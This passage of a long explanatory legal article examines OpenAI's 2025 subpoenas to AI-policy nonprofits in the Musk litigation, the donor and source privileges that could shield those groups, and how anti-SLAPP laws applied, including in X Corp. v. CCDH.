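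For the other groups, Kwon relied on the facts that they opposed the restructuring, as Musk did, and had campaigned after he sued. Neither fact is strong evidence that Musk was behind them. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT, replied that most of the AI safety community was skeptical of the change. The San Francisco Foundation, a charity, had its own reason to object because it was concerned about charitable assets. By OpenAI's account, the possible restructuring became public in about the fall of 2024, shortly after Musk filed his federal suit, so campaigns against it were bound to come after the suit, whoever paid for them.

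### What lawyers and other observers thought

James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that it was "really hard" to see how funding from Musk would be relevant to the lawsuit, especially when the links were so speculative. He accepted that Kwon's approach might be appropriate in large-scale litigation between "behemoths" such as X and OpenAI, but called it "really oppressive" when aimed at nonprofits. He said that if OpenAI had wanted to show good faith, it could have offered to pay their legal fees.

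Grimmelmann's distinction has a basis in the rules. Proportionality depends partly on each side's resources and how much the information matters to the case. A request that Meta's legal department could handle in a week may be disproportionate for a group with one employee.

Page was less dismissive of the Musk connection. He thought the counterclaims gave OpenAI a right to relevant information from outsiders, provided its requests were well-founded and narrowly tailored. He believed they were neither, and that the subpoenas looked like either a fishing expedition or deliberate intimidation.

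The people who publicly called the subpoenas routine were mostly on OpenAI's side. Kwon used to be the company's general counsel. No independent lawyer appears to have publicly defended the full set of requests. This is weaker evidence against the requests than it might seem, because corporate litigators have little to gain from arguing on X, and Page had worked with some of the groups.

Timothy Lee, a journalist, wrote that in 20 years of covering such cases he had never heard of a company behaving like this. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, called Lee's phrase "scorched-earth" "extremely hyperbolic". Lee also offered a more innocent explanation, that OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. That would help explain why a request about SB 53 ended up in a lawsuit about OpenAI's founding. But after reading the criticism, Kwon defended the subpoenas instead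 of blaming the law firm for going too far.

### The August 29 order

Koenig reported that on August 29, 2025, the magistrate judge ruled that discovery into Musk's bid and any part Meta played in it would have to wait.

The order therefore postponed this discovery without ruling it out. Press reports do not give an end date for the postponement. Musk's lawyers had argued that the material was irrelevant to the current phase of the case, and the spring 2026 trial did not cover the counterclaims, so OpenAI most likely had to wait until the court turned to them.

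Critics of the subpoenas often cite a remark by the judge from the same month. According to Field, the court had earlier let OpenAI pursue discovery about Musk's acquisition efforts and his past plans for the company. The judge was now reconsidering, "having seen the scope of the discovery and potential discovery" that OpenAI sought under that permission.

Nathan Calvin described this as a judge chastising OpenAI "more broadly" for its conduct in discovery. That is fair, because the judge was plainly unhappy with how much discovery OpenAI wanted. But thezvi used the remark to criticize the subpoena to Encode, as if the judge had considered that subpoena. The reported dispute was about Musk's bid and Meta's documents, and nothing in the coverage indicates that the judge reviewed the nonprofits' subpoenas. OpenAI had served Encode, Tyler Johnston and Max Tegmark by then, so "potential discovery"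 might have included their files, but that is a guess.

The order still weakened OpenAI's position toward the nonprofits. OpenAI had asked Calvin for all documents about the bid, and he could now have answered that a judge had put that subject on hold. The order would also have made it harder for OpenAI to cite the bid as its reason for asking about anything else.

OpenAI served the Future of Life Institute on October 2, after the order. Whether the subpoena conflicted with the order depends on the subpoena's wording, which the institute has not published. Requests about the bid would have conflicted with the order, but requests about Musk's donations might not have, because his main claim was that he had given money to OpenAI for a specific purpose. The paperwork for his 2015 donation to the institute could have shown how he normally attached conditions to a gift. OpenAI has not said that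 this was its reason for the subpoena.

### Was Musk behind any of the groups?

The Future of Life Institute has the best-documented ties to Musk. He gave it $10 million in 2015 and served as an outside adviser. In March 2023 Reuters reported that a European Union register listed the Musk Foundation as one of the institute's main funders. That same month the institute published an open letter, which Musk signed, calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The counterclaims cite his support for this "moratorium" as part of his campaign, and allege that it would have stalled OpenAI while he caught up.

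So OpenAI had a better reason to ask the institute about Musk than to ask any of the other groups. But the known facts do not show that he directed the institute's criticism of the restructuring. He announced the 2015 gift 11 months before OpenAI launched. Tens of thousands of people signed the pause letter, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers. The institute did not depend on Musk by then either, since Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had given it cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars in 2021.

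OpenAI does not appear to have published evidence that Musk funded or directed any of the other six groups. The most specific public clue was the name of the company that owned the CANI chair's home, and the owners had an innocent explanation for the name.

The jury decided only that Musk had sued too late, so it did not need to consider who had paid for campaigns against OpenAI. The company continued to make wider accusations against him. In April 2026 Kwon asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). Kwon wrote that Musk had repeatedly tried to take control of the nonprofit for personal gain.

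Evidence about the groups could still emerge, because parties often keep discovery material confidential and OpenAI's counterclaims were still pending in August 2026. But OpenAI made its suspicions public in September 2025, and more than a year later the public record contains little to support them.

### Should outside groups have to name their funders?

O'Leary said that OpenAI's main goal was transparency about who funded its critics. There is a serious argument for this when a group files an amicus brief, because judges may give more weight to a brief they think comes from a disinterested organization, and a litigant could secretly pay several organizations to repeat its arguments. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse's proposed AMICUS Act would make frequent filers disclose their major donors. Opponents reply that a court can judge a brief by its reasoning, and that some donors would stop supporting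 unpopular causes if their names became public.

The existing rules require much less than OpenAI asked for. Rule 29 of the federal appellate rules makes a private group disclose whether a party to the case helped write its brief or paid for it. The group must also name anyone else who gave money specifically for the brief, apart from its own members and lawyers. An amendment that was due to take effect on December 1, 2026 also requires a group to disclose when a party has recently supplied at least a quarter of its annual revenue.

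If Encode had filed its brief in an appeal under the amended rule, it would have had to disclose Musk's funding if he had provided 30 percent of its budget, but not if he had provided 10 percent. It would not have had to name an ordinary donor who owned shares in one of OpenAI's competitors.

Rule 29 applies only in the courts of appeals, and Encode filed in a trial court. Federal trial courts have no national rule on amicus briefs, so the judge largely decides whether to accept one and on what terms. When Encode filed in December 2024, OpenAI could have asked Gonzalez Rogers to make the group disclose any support from Musk. That would have cost everyone far less than a subpoena, and the judge would have had the answer while still considering the brief.

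## What protects a group's donors, sources and strategy from a subpoena?

A group that receives a subpoena can rely on the ordinary limits on discovery and on the First Amendment, which gives some protection to donor lists, internal strategy and, in some cases, confidential sources. The group can send a written objection before arguing any of this in court.

### From delivery to a judge's order

A subpoena for documents sets a date and place for producing them, and the place must be within 100 miles of where the recipient lives, works or regularly does business. The subpoena must also include the text of the parts of Rule 45 that set out the recipient's protections and duties, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *Comparison of Prior Federal Civil Rule 45*. So a nonprofit director without a lawyer can learn about the right to object from the subpoena itself.

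The recipient first has to stop deleting records. *Subpoenas*, a guide for lawyers by Lender and Friedmann, lists a litigation hold among the critical first steps. This is an instruction to everyone in the organization to keep any emails, texts and files that the subpoena might cover. In a small advocacy group, it may mean turning off disappearing messages on personal phones. The group needs to do this even if it plans to refuse every request, because a judge may later order it to comply.

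The recipient sends a written objection to the lawyer who issued the subpoena and does not have to file anything in court. OpenAI served the Future of Life Institute on October 2, 2025, so under the 14-day limit the institute had until October 16 at the latest to object. Recipients typically object on grounds of privilege, relevance, or burden and expense, according to Potter Anderson's *The Basics of Responding to Third-Party Subpoenas in Federal Court*. Those who miss the deadline generally lose the right to object, though judges sometimes excuse a delay when a subpoena is very broad.

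Once a subpoena's recipient has objected, only a judge can compel it to produce documents, and *Rule 45* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows this "only as directed in the order". Potter Anderson cites *Flatow v. Islamic Republic of Iran*, a 2000 case in which the court could not punish a non-party for withholding documents because the non-party had objected in time. Encode could likewise withhold its files until a judge ordered it to produce them.

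An objection does not excuse anyone from testifying. Someone subpoenaed to testify has to file a motion to quash, according to *Filing an objection or a notice of intent*, a guide for journalists from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. A recipient can also file this motion against a demand for documents. Filing it gets a ruling sooner, but the recipient then has to pay for a court fight that the sender might never have started if the recipient had only objected.

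If the lawyers cannot agree on what to produce, the side seeking the documents first files a motion to compel in the recipient's local federal court. For Nathan Calvin, that would probably have been the one in Washington. The local judge can transfer the dispute to the court hearing the main case if the recipient agrees or the circumstances are exceptional.

*Apple Inc v Match Group Inc* (2021), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes disputes over Apple's subpoenas to some of its critics. The disputes began in Texas, Illinois and Washington, DC, and were all transferred to California. There they went to Thomas Hixson, the magistrate judge who later handled discovery in Musk's case against OpenAI. A nonprofit fighting OpenAI's subpoena could also have ended up before him.

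### The ordinary test

A judge must quash or narrow a subpoena that demands privileged material or imposes an undue burden. The recipient must establish the privilege or burden, and the sender must show that the documents are relevant.

To assess proportionality under Rule 26, judges consider:

- how important the issues in the case are
- how much money is at stake
- which side has better access to the information
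- what resources each side has
- how much the documents would help resolve the case
- whether the burden or expense outweighs the likely benefit

The importance of Musk's case and the money at stake favored extensive discovery overall, but they were weaker reasons for a particular request to a group as small as Encode. A judge could accept that the case needs a lot of evidence and still find that a nonprofit's emails would add almost nothing.

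Judges often start with these ordinary rules, so a recipient may win without relying on the First Amendment. In the Apple dispute, Hixson first concluded that the company's requests were irrelevant, disproportionate or otherwise improper. He also addressed the constitutional argument because Apple could appeal.

### How the associational privilege developed

In the 1950s, Alabama went to court to stop the NAACP, the civil rights organization, from operating in the state. A state judge ordered the group to hand over its membership lists, then held it in contempt and fined it $100,000 when it refused. The NAACP had evidence that members whose names came out had lost jobs and faced threats. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court ruled that the state had not justified its demand. People would be less willing to join a controversial group if their opponents could find out, so forced disclosure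 could restrict their freedom to associate much as a direct ban would.

Courts have applied the privilege in purely private lawsuits, so it isn't limited to demands from a government like Alabama. A private company like OpenAI also uses a court's power when it obtains documents through a lawsuit. Judge Raymond Fisher's opinion in *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010) cites earlier decisions applying the privilege in private suits, from California and from the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Oklahoma. Tyler Johnston could have relied on the Tenth Circuit's decision if OpenAI had taken him to court in Oklahoma.

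*Perry* concerned Proposition 8, the 2008 ballot measure that banned same-sex marriage in California. Two couples challenged the ban and asked its official proponents for their internal campaign messages. The trial judge thought the privilege protected, at most, the identities of rank-and-file volunteers. He reviewed a sample of 60 documents and ordered the proponents to produce 21 of them. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, reversed him. Fisher wrote that if a campaign's private messages could come out in a lawsuit, people might not join, and those who did would speak less freely.

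The Ninth Circuit set out a test with two stages:

1. The group must show that disclosure would arguably harm its freedom to associate, for example by leading to harassment or driving members away. It does not have to prove that the harm is certain.
2. If the group succeeds, the party that wants the documents must justify the demand. It has to show that the information is highly relevant, that the request avoids unnecessary interference with protected activity, and that it cannot get the information elsewhere. The judge then weighs the need for the information against the harm.

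"Highly relevant" is a tougher standard than ordinary relevance under Rule 26. The court limited its ruling on campaign messages to private, internal discussions of strategy and messaging among a core group. It did not give the same protection to leaflets and other messages meant to persuade voters.

The Supreme Court strengthened the protection for donors in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). California had required charities that raised money in the state to give its attorney general the names of their major donors, even without any suspicion of wrongdoing. The Court struck down the requirement 6–3. It applied *exacting scrutiny*, which requires a substantial relation between the disclosure and an important government interest, and the majority added that the demand must be narrowly tailored to that interest. California lost mainly because it had collected thousands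 of donor lists but rarely used them to investigate fraud.

Exacting scrutiny does not always protect donors. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Court upheld a law requiring political campaigns to disclose their contributors. Voters have an obvious reason to know who funds a candidate's campaign. OpenAI would have needed to show a comparably good reason for learning the name of every Encode donor.

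### What First Choice added in 2026

On April 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport*. First Choice is a religious nonprofit that counsels pregnant women in New Jersey. In 2023 the state's attorney general, Matthew Platkin, subpoenaed 28 categories of documents from it, including the name, phone number, address and employer of every donor except those who had given through one web page. His office had received no public complaints about the group, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court rules for First Choice in landmark donor privacy decision* (2026). The case is named for Jennifer Davenport, who was attorney general by the time of the ruling.

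First Choice sued in federal court, but the lower courts dismissed the case because no state judge had yet ordered the group to produce anything. The Supreme Court disagreed, and Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that a demand for donor names burdens a group's rights "not just when a demand is enforced, but when it is made", and that the burden lasts as long as the demand is outstanding. At oral argument, Justice Elena Kagan had questioned whether an ordinary donor would be reassured that a court still had to approve the subpoena, according to Ropes & Gray's *Supreme Court Reinforces Donor Privacy Protections, Permitting Immediate Federal Court Challenge* (2026).

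The justices ruled only that First Choice had standing, meaning a sufficient injury to bring its case. They did not decide whether the subpoena was lawful, as King & Spalding's *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* points out, and they sent the case back to the appeals court. First Choice had sued under Section 1983, a civil rights statute that allows suits against people acting with state authority, so a nonprofit could not normally use it against a company such as OpenAI.

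The reasoning could still help a nonprofit in a dispute with a company, particularly at the first stage of *Perry*, where the group has to show harm. OpenAI's critics could not have cited the decision in 2025 because it came months after OpenAI subpoenaed them. They could cite it now if OpenAI asked a judge to enforce those subpoenas or sent new ones.

### Chevron and Amazon Watch

The closest precedent for OpenAI's subpoenas comes from Chevron's fight over oil pollution in the Ecuadorian Amazon. In 2011 a court in Ecuador ordered Chevron to pay billions of dollars for the pollution. Chevron sued Steven Donziger, an American lawyer for the Ecuadorian plaintiffs, and others in New York under a federal racketeering law. The company accused them of bribing a judge, ghostwriting expert reports and running a pressure campaign in the United States.

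Amazon Watch, an environmental nonprofit, had criticized Chevron for years. It was not a party to either case, but Chevron alleged that Donziger's side had used it as a mouthpiece. The company subpoenaed the group's documents and sought testimony from its executive director, Atossa Soltani. Paul Paz y Miño, a staff member, wrote in *We Beat Chevron, but the Fight for Real Justice Continues* (2013) that one of Chevron's 60 law firms had served him with a subpoena on his doorstep.

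Chevron wanted all documents about six named campaigns and about any protests, rallies, marches or petitions concerning the company. It also asked about "related websites", which it defined to include more than 60 web addresses, among them Amnesty International and Huffington Post pages.

Amazon Watch asked a federal court in San Francisco to quash the subpoenas. In *Chevron Corp. v. Donziger* (2013), Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins applied *Perry* and found the group's evidence of harm sufficient. Paz y Miño and the group's program coordinator for Ecuador had said that staff would stop discussing strategy openly, that supporters would be less willing to sign petitions, and that communities in the Amazon would stop reporting abuses if what they said might reach Chevron or the Ecuadorian government. The coordinator added that people had followed, photographed and filmed him.

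Chevron replied that the First Amendment did not protect Amazon Watch, because the group's campaign was helping a fraud. But the company's lawyer admitted at the hearing that no court had allowed discovery on the ground that a pressure campaign fell outside the First Amendment. Cousins wrote that even if Amazon Watch had been a mouthpiece for Donziger's side, nothing suggested it had done more than advocate. He was also reluctant to decide whether the group had joined a conspiracy when he was supervising only a subpoena. Lewis Kaplan, the judge hearing the main case in New York, had found probable cause to suspect fraud in five instances, none involving Amazon Watch.

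Cousins used those five instances to judge what was highly relevant, and most of what Chevron wanted had little to do with them. He called the requests "egregiously overbroad". Chevron also had other sources, including the law firm Patton Boggs, from which Kaplan had recently allowed it to get documents.

The judge quashed both subpoenas but gave Chevron two weeks to issue narrower ones, and warned that he would penalize the company if it repeated its mistakes. According to Fox Business' *Judge rejects Chevron subpoena of advocacy group in Ecuador case*, he said he had to "err on the side of protecting the First Amendment activity".

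Chevron won its racketeering case before Kaplan the following year, so Amazon Watch's protection did not depend on Chevron having a weak case. The Amazon Watch ruling would have worked against OpenAI, because Chevron had at least alleged that Amazon Watch served its opponents, whereas OpenAI did not mention any of the seven nonprofits in its counterclaims. Even proof that Musk had influenced one of them would not automatically have given OpenAI access to that group's files.

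The Apple dispute also bears on OpenAI's argument that its critics might have backers with a commercial interest in harming it. Apple, facing antitrust suits over its App Store, wanted documents about the Coalition for App Fairness, a group of app developers that campaigned against its policies. Members such as Match, which makes dating apps, had an obvious commercial interest in the outcome. Hixson still found that the First Amendment largely barred Apple's requests to Match. When Apple later asked him to cancel the ruling, he refused, partly because Google had just sent Match and the coalition nearly identical demands.

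These decisions are persuasive, but other judges do not have to follow them. Chevron also subpoenaed email companies for account information about people who were not defendants in its case. Amazon Watch reports that Cousins blocked most of the requests to Google and Yahoo about account holders represented by two civil liberties groups. Kaplan, sitting in another court in New York State, refused to block a similar demand to Microsoft.

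### Messages to lawmakers

A recent Idaho case more closely resembles OpenAI's request about SB 53. Abortion-rights advocates were challenging a 2023 state law that restricts helping minors get abortions without their parents' knowledge. They subpoenaed Right to Life of Idaho, an anti-abortion group that had worked on the bill.

The group lost most of its first attempt to quash the subpoena. In *Matsumoto v. Labrador* (2025), Magistrate Judge Debora Grasham of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho rejected its argument that the harm was "self-evident". The group had not filed a privilege log (a list describing the documents it wanted to withhold), and its only sworn statement was too general. But she limited the subpoena to messages and materials the group had sent to legislators or their staff, because internal drafts that lawmakers never saw could not help explain why they passed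 the law.

The group tried again with a log and a more specific statement. In *Matsumoto v. Labrador* (2026), Grasham accepted that disclosure could discourage people from working with the group. She also found the messages highly relevant, because the lawsuit depended partly on whether Idaho's legislators had meant to restrict travel between states. But she quashed the subpoena because the plaintiffs had not tried less intrusive methods, such as a public records request. She allowed them to seek the messages again if those methods failed.

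von Spakovsky (2022), in *Nonparty Subpoenas*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, argues that outside groups' activities are irrelevant when a case concerns the legality of a statute. Grasham did not go that far. If a court has to decide why legislators passed a law, what lobbyists told them can matter. Musk's case against OpenAI did not raise any such question about SB 53.

### Can a watchdog group protect its sources?

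The Midas Project's files raised a different problem because the group had spoken confidentially with former OpenAI employees while preparing *The OpenAI Files*. Many federal courts recognize a qualified reporter's privilege, which can protect a journalist's sources and unpublished material unless the other side shows a strong enough need for them.

People who don't work for newspapers can also claim the privilege. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1977), an Oklahoma case, the Tenth Circuit extended it to a documentary filmmaker who was not a regular reporter. In *Shoen v. Shoen* (1993), the Ninth Circuit applied it to the author of a book and asked whether he had gathered the information in order to publish it. The Midas Project could reasonably claim the privilege for the interviews behind its report. It would have more trouble protecting messages to congressional staff, which it presumably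 sent as a campaigner.

Independence can also affect a claim to the reporter's privilege. In another part of the Chevron dispute, the company sought unused footage from Joseph Berlinger, who had made *Crude*, a documentary about the Ecuador case. In *Chevron v. Berlinger* (2011), a federal appeals court in New York ruled that he had not shown he was working independently. Donziger had approached him about making the film, and Berlinger had removed a scene at the request of the plaintiffs' side. If Musk had commissioned *The OpenAI Files*, the Midas Project's claim to the privilege could have been weaker.

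The associational privilege may also protect some sources, as it did for Amazon Watch's contacts in Ecuador. But it does not cover everyone an advocate talks to. A congressional aide who once answered an email from Johnston, for example, is not necessarily his associate. Grasham quoted a Texas judge who warned that a privilege broad enough to cover all such contacts would "swallow the discovery process altogether".

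Because Calvin was Encode's general counsel, attorney-client privilege would also normally protect his confidential legal advice to the group, but not emails in which he lobbied for a bill.

### What a protective order can do

A judge can issue a *protective order* so that a lawsuit can use sensitive documents while limiting their exposure. The order may restrict the documents to the lawyers, forbid their use outside the case or let the subpoenaed group black out names. The judge can also read disputed material privately before deciding whether the other side should see it.

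Such orders work reasonably well for business secrets. In another dispute over an Apple subpoena, Hixson told the game company Valve to remove many of its redactions because protective orders already covered its sales and revenue figures, according to Law Street Media's *Court Tells Valve to Turn Over Docs*. Valve mainly needed to keep the figures from competitors and the public.

A protective order that lets only the opposing lawyers see a group's documents may not be enough, because the group may need to keep them from the company those lawyers represent. Former OpenAI employees who spoke to the Midas Project would hardly be reassured to learn that only OpenAI's lawyers could see their names. Fisher wrote in *Perry* that a protective order can reduce the harm and may count against a group's claim, but is not decisive. The Supreme Court took a similar view of donor lists in *First Choice*,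 noting that even confidential records can be leaked or hacked.

### Three of OpenAI's requests to Encode

If OpenAI had taken Calvin to court in Washington, D.C., the judge would not have had to follow *Perry*, though the Ninth Circuit based its test partly on decisions from courts there. In a dispute parallel to the Idaho case, the federal court in D.C. also quashed a subpoena to the National Right to Life Committee, and the plaintiffs have appealed. The likely results below assume that the judge would use a test close to the one in *Perry*.

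The request about Musk's gifts (No. 4) had the best chance of being enforced. Its connection to the counterclaims was weak, but a judge might have found it sufficient under the ordinary relevance standard. Encode said Musk had never given it anything, so it would have struggled to show that the request endangered its relationships with donors.

The judge would probably have narrowed OpenAI's request. It asked for all documents about any "contemplated" or "potential" gift, which could include an internal memo on whether to approach Musk for money. OpenAI needed only enough to show whether he had paid Encode. If Encode had proved a risk to its associational rights, OpenAI would also have had to explain why it could not get the answer from Musk.

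**All funders (No. 5).** OpenAI would probably have lost on this request. To claim the privilege, Encode would have needed evidence of harm, such as a sworn statement from a fundraiser that donors who worked in the AI industry would stop giving if OpenAI learned their names. OpenAI would then have had to show that each name was highly relevant to its dispute with Musk.

A judge could have addressed possible indirect gifts from Musk by limiting the request to money that Encode knew or suspected had come from him, and by telling OpenAI to examine Musk's records first. If those records had shown a payment to an intermediary that also funded Encode, OpenAI could then have asked Encode a narrower question.

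Request No. 7, which concerned SB 53, would probably have failed even without the First Amendment, because the bill had so little to do with the counterclaims. The request also covered Encode's drafts, strategy and discussions with allies, which are close to the kind of campaign planning that *Perry* protects.

OpenAI would have had a slightly better chance of obtaining the messages Calvin sent to legislators, because those had already left the organization. But even the Idaho plaintiffs, who were challenging the law their subpoena concerned, had to try other sources first. At most, a judge might have allowed OpenAI to ask about Musk's role in SB 53.

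### The cost of claiming a privilege

None of this protection is automatic. A group has to object by the deadline and, if the dispute reaches court, support its objection with evidence. Right to Life of Idaho lost a privilege claim in December 2025 and won the same kind of claim in April 2026, largely because it had improved its paperwork. A small nonprofit may not learn how specific its evidence has to be until a judge has ruled against it.

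The privilege log can itself reveal sensitive information. The Idaho log identified messages between three people at the group, a national ally, legislators and their staff. A normal log from the Midas Project might have given OpenAI the names of former employees who had spoken to the group. Fisher required only "some form of a privilege log", so a lawyer could ask to describe such messages by category, without names. But someone still has to read and sort the documents and argue with the other side over the log's contents.

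A judge who orders a non-party to produce material must protect it from significant expense, but only if it objected first, according to a U.S. Courts document. Encode apparently never had to prove its privilege claim in court, so its objection succeeded without a ruling that other nonprofits could use.

A group may choose to hand over its documents even after winning the legal argument. The ACLU of Northern California, which had opposed Proposition 8, also received a subpoena for its campaign files in *Perry*. The Ninth Circuit recognized that the First Amendment protects private messages between organizations working together on a political cause. The ACLU of Northern California welcomed this as an important victory but then turned over its documents, because continuing the dispute would have delayed a decision on same-sex marriage.

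## Do anti-SLAPP laws help?

A privilege can protect a group's files from a subpoena, but it does not stop a company from suing the group. Anti-SLAPP laws let the target of a lawsuit over public speech seek an early dismissal and often recover legal fees. California has one of the strongest, though it is weaker in federal court. California's law would not have helped Encode, which OpenAI subpoenaed but did not sue.

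### How California's statute works

California passed section 425.16 of its Code of Civil Procedure in 1992. In *Newport Harbor Ventures, LLC v. Morris Cerullo World Evangelism* (2018), the Supreme Court of California described its purpose as resolving meritless lawsuits that threaten free speech "quickly and relatively inexpensively". A defendant normally has 60 days after receiving the complaint to file a *special motion to strike*. The judge then applies a two-step test:

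1. The defendant must show that the claim arises from an act of free speech or petitioning on a public issue.
2. If the defendant shows this, the plaintiff must establish a probability of winning. Otherwise the judge strikes the claim.

To show a "probability" of winning, the plaintiff needs only a legally valid claim and enough evidence to support a verdict if a jury believed it. For example, a property developer who sues a resident for defamation would need some evidence that what the resident told the council was false.

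Filing the motion also freezes discovery, as Tate explains in *California's Anti-SLAPP Legislation*. The freeze lasts until the judge rules on the motion, though the judge can allow particular requests for a good reason. This means a company cannot sue a critic and immediately use the lawsuit to get the critic's emails and donor list. The judge should normally hear the motion within 30 days, according to Terms.Law's *CA Anti-SLAPP Motion CCP 425.16*.

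A defendant who wins an anti-SLAPP motion can recover legal fees from the plaintiff. This makes it easier for a small nonprofit to find a lawyer, because the lawyer can hope to collect from the company that sued. If the motion fails, the plaintiff gets fees only if the motion was frivolous or meant to cause delay.

The statute can hurt plaintiffs with genuine claims. Boyer and Persoff (2016), in *You just got SLAPPed; What now?*, point out that a plaintiff must produce evidence within months of filing, usually without discovery. Someone who needs the defendant's documents to prove a case may lose before seeing them.

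### Why it does not stop a subpoena

The special motion is used to strike legal claims, and a subpoena is not a legal claim. OpenAI did not accuse Encode of breaking the law or seek damages from it, so Encode had no claim to strike. It also could not have used the motion to pause discovery in Musk's case, because Encode was not a defendant there.

A California appeals court confirmed this limit in *Tendler v. www.jewishsurvivors.blogspot.com* (2008). A rabbi had obtained California subpoenas for an Ohio case to identify anonymous bloggers who had criticized him. One blogger filed an anti-SLAPP motion. The court held that a request for a subpoena is not a "cause of action", so the statute did not apply and the blogger could not collect fees under it.

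California's ordinary subpoena rules offer some help. The Digital Media Law Project's *Anti-SLAPP Law in California* explains that people can ask a judge to quash a demand for information that would identify them. Under section 1987.2 of the California Code of Civil Procedure, a judge who rules on a motion to quash *may* award legal fees if the subpoena was oppressive or the losing side lacked substantial justification.

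The judge *must* award fees only if the subpoena seeks a speaker's identity from an internet company for a case outside California, the case arises from that person's online speech, and the party seeking the name has failed to show even a basic claim. This would help an anonymous blogger, but it would not have helped Encode, because OpenAI already knew who Encode was.

The discretionary fee rule would have suited the nonprofits better, since a judge might well find a demand for all of a group's files on a bill oppressive. But it applies only to subpoenas from California state courts, and OpenAI's came from a federal court under Rule 45. If Musk had kept his case in state court, the San Francisco Foundation could have used the California rule, but Encode would probably have had to rely on local rules in Washington, DC.

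An advocacy group that sues a company over an abusive subpoena could see the suit backfire. California courts treat steps in a lawsuit as petitioning, so the company could respond with its own anti-SLAPP motion and recover its fees from the group. A Texas abortion fund ran into a similar problem after it sued a woman who had tried to question one of its leaders under oath. In May 2026, the Texas Supreme Court revived the woman's anti-SLAPP motion against the fund (Martínez, 2026, *Texas Justices Revive Anti-SLAPP Bid In Abortion Fund Suit*).

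### X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate

The statute worked much better for a nonprofit that another of Musk's companies sued. In July 2023, X Corp., which runs the social network formerly called Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which studies harmful content online. CCDH had disputed Musk's claim that hate speech on the network had fallen, and had estimated that ten accounts he had reinstated would bring in up to $19 million a year in advertising. X said CCDH's reports had driven advertisers away and cost it at least tens of millions of dollars.

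X did not sue for defamation, which would have required it to show that CCDH had published something false. Judge Charles Breyer's order in *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc* (2024) lists four other claims:

- **Breach of contract.** CCDH had used a tool to copy posts automatically, known as scraping, which the network's terms of service prohibited.
- **Violation of a federal computer-hacking law.** X alleged that CCDH had used another nonprofit's login to reach X's data at Brandwatch, a company that analyzes social media.
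- **Interference with a contract.** X said this access disrupted its agreement with Brandwatch.
- **Inducing a breach of that contract.** X said CCDH had caused Brandwatch to break the agreement.

X also sued the European Climate Foundation, which owned the login, and unnamed "supporters and funders" of CCDH, whom it planned to name once it learned who they were. If the case had reached discovery, X could have argued that CCDH's donor records were directly relevant. OpenAI could hardly make that argument about Encode's donor records.

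CCDH filed a special motion under California's anti-SLAPP statute to strike the three state-law claims. The statute does not cover federal claims, so CCDH asked Judge Breyer to dismiss the hacking claim under the ordinary rules.

X argued that the case concerned data security, not speech. Breyer disagreed, finding that writing the reports was clearly protected and that collecting the data for them was too, because gathering news is part of reporting it. X replied that planning to publish something doesn't entitle anyone to ignore a contract. Breyer wrote that this affected whether X could win, but not whether the statute applied.

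X also said it would have had the same claims if CCDH had never published its February 2023 report. But all three state-law claims required X to show damage, and its main losses came from advertisers who had read CCDH's work. Breyer wrote that X wanted "to have it both ways" by avoiding the burdens of a defamation claim while seeking damages for harm to its reputation. The Knight First Amendment Institute and several civil liberties groups had made a similar argument in an amicus brief.

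X's one possible answer was that it had also spent money investigating how CCDH got the data. According to Engadget's *Judge dismisses X's lawsuit against anti-hate group*, Breyer thought any such spending was not a response to harm from the scraping itself. Fortune (2024) reported that he struck or dismissed all four claims on March 25, 2024, and did not let X amend its complaint.

The ruling is a strong precedent for groups that scrape data or use leaked access for research, but X made its suit easier for Breyer to dismiss by filling the complaint with attacks on CCDH's conclusions. A company that complained only about an overloaded server, and could prove what the repairs cost, would have a better chance.

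X appealed, and around the end of September 2026 Ninth Circuit judges sounded skeptical of its case, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. One questioned X's theory of contract damages, and another doubted that the nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information. The court does not appear to have ruled yet. CCDH won dismissal in eight months but has now been defending the case for more than three years.

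### What changes in federal court

When a federal court hears a state-law claim, it uses state law to decide who should win but mostly follows federal procedure. Anti-SLAPP laws are hard to classify as substance or procedure because they protect a right to speak through a procedural device.

Most of the federal appeals courts that have considered the question refuse to apply anti-SLAPP motions. *Brief in Opposition* (Praskievicz, 2026), a Supreme Court filing for a party who opposed such a motion, lists the courts covering New York, Texas, Georgia and Washington, DC among those that refuse. The Tenth Circuit has also refused to apply New Mexico's law. Only the First and Ninth Circuits had allowed the motions. Brett Kavanaugh wrote the Washington decision in 2015, before he joined the Supreme Court. He reasoned that the federal rules do not require plaintiffs to show that they are likely to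 win before going to trial.

CCDH was therefore lucky that X sued in California. If a company sued Encode in federal court in Washington, D.C., Encode could ask for dismissal under the ordinary rules but not under the District's anti-SLAPP law.

The Ninth Circuit has also weakened California's statute. In *Metabolife v. Wornick* (2001), it held that the automatic freeze could not block discovery that a plaintiff needed to answer a motion based on evidence. In a 2018 case involving Planned Parenthood, it clarified that the plaintiff normally gets discovery first when the defendant relies on evidence. If the defendant argues only that the claim is legally defective, the judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether they would be enough.

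CCDH argued only that X's claims were legally defective. A group that wanted to use evidence to defend its report's accuracy might first have to show the company's lawyers its drafts and notes.

In October 2025 the Ninth Circuit took away another protection in *Gopher Media LLC v. Melone* (2025). The case grew out of a quarrel over parking outside a San Diego pizza shop. According to the shop's lawyers, the owner of Gopher Media, a digital marketing company, paid employees to post more than 140 fake reviews of the shop. He and his company then sued the shop, which filed counterclaims over the reviews. Gopher Media and its owner responded with an anti-SLAPP motion, which the trial judge rejected because the reviews were part of a private dispute.

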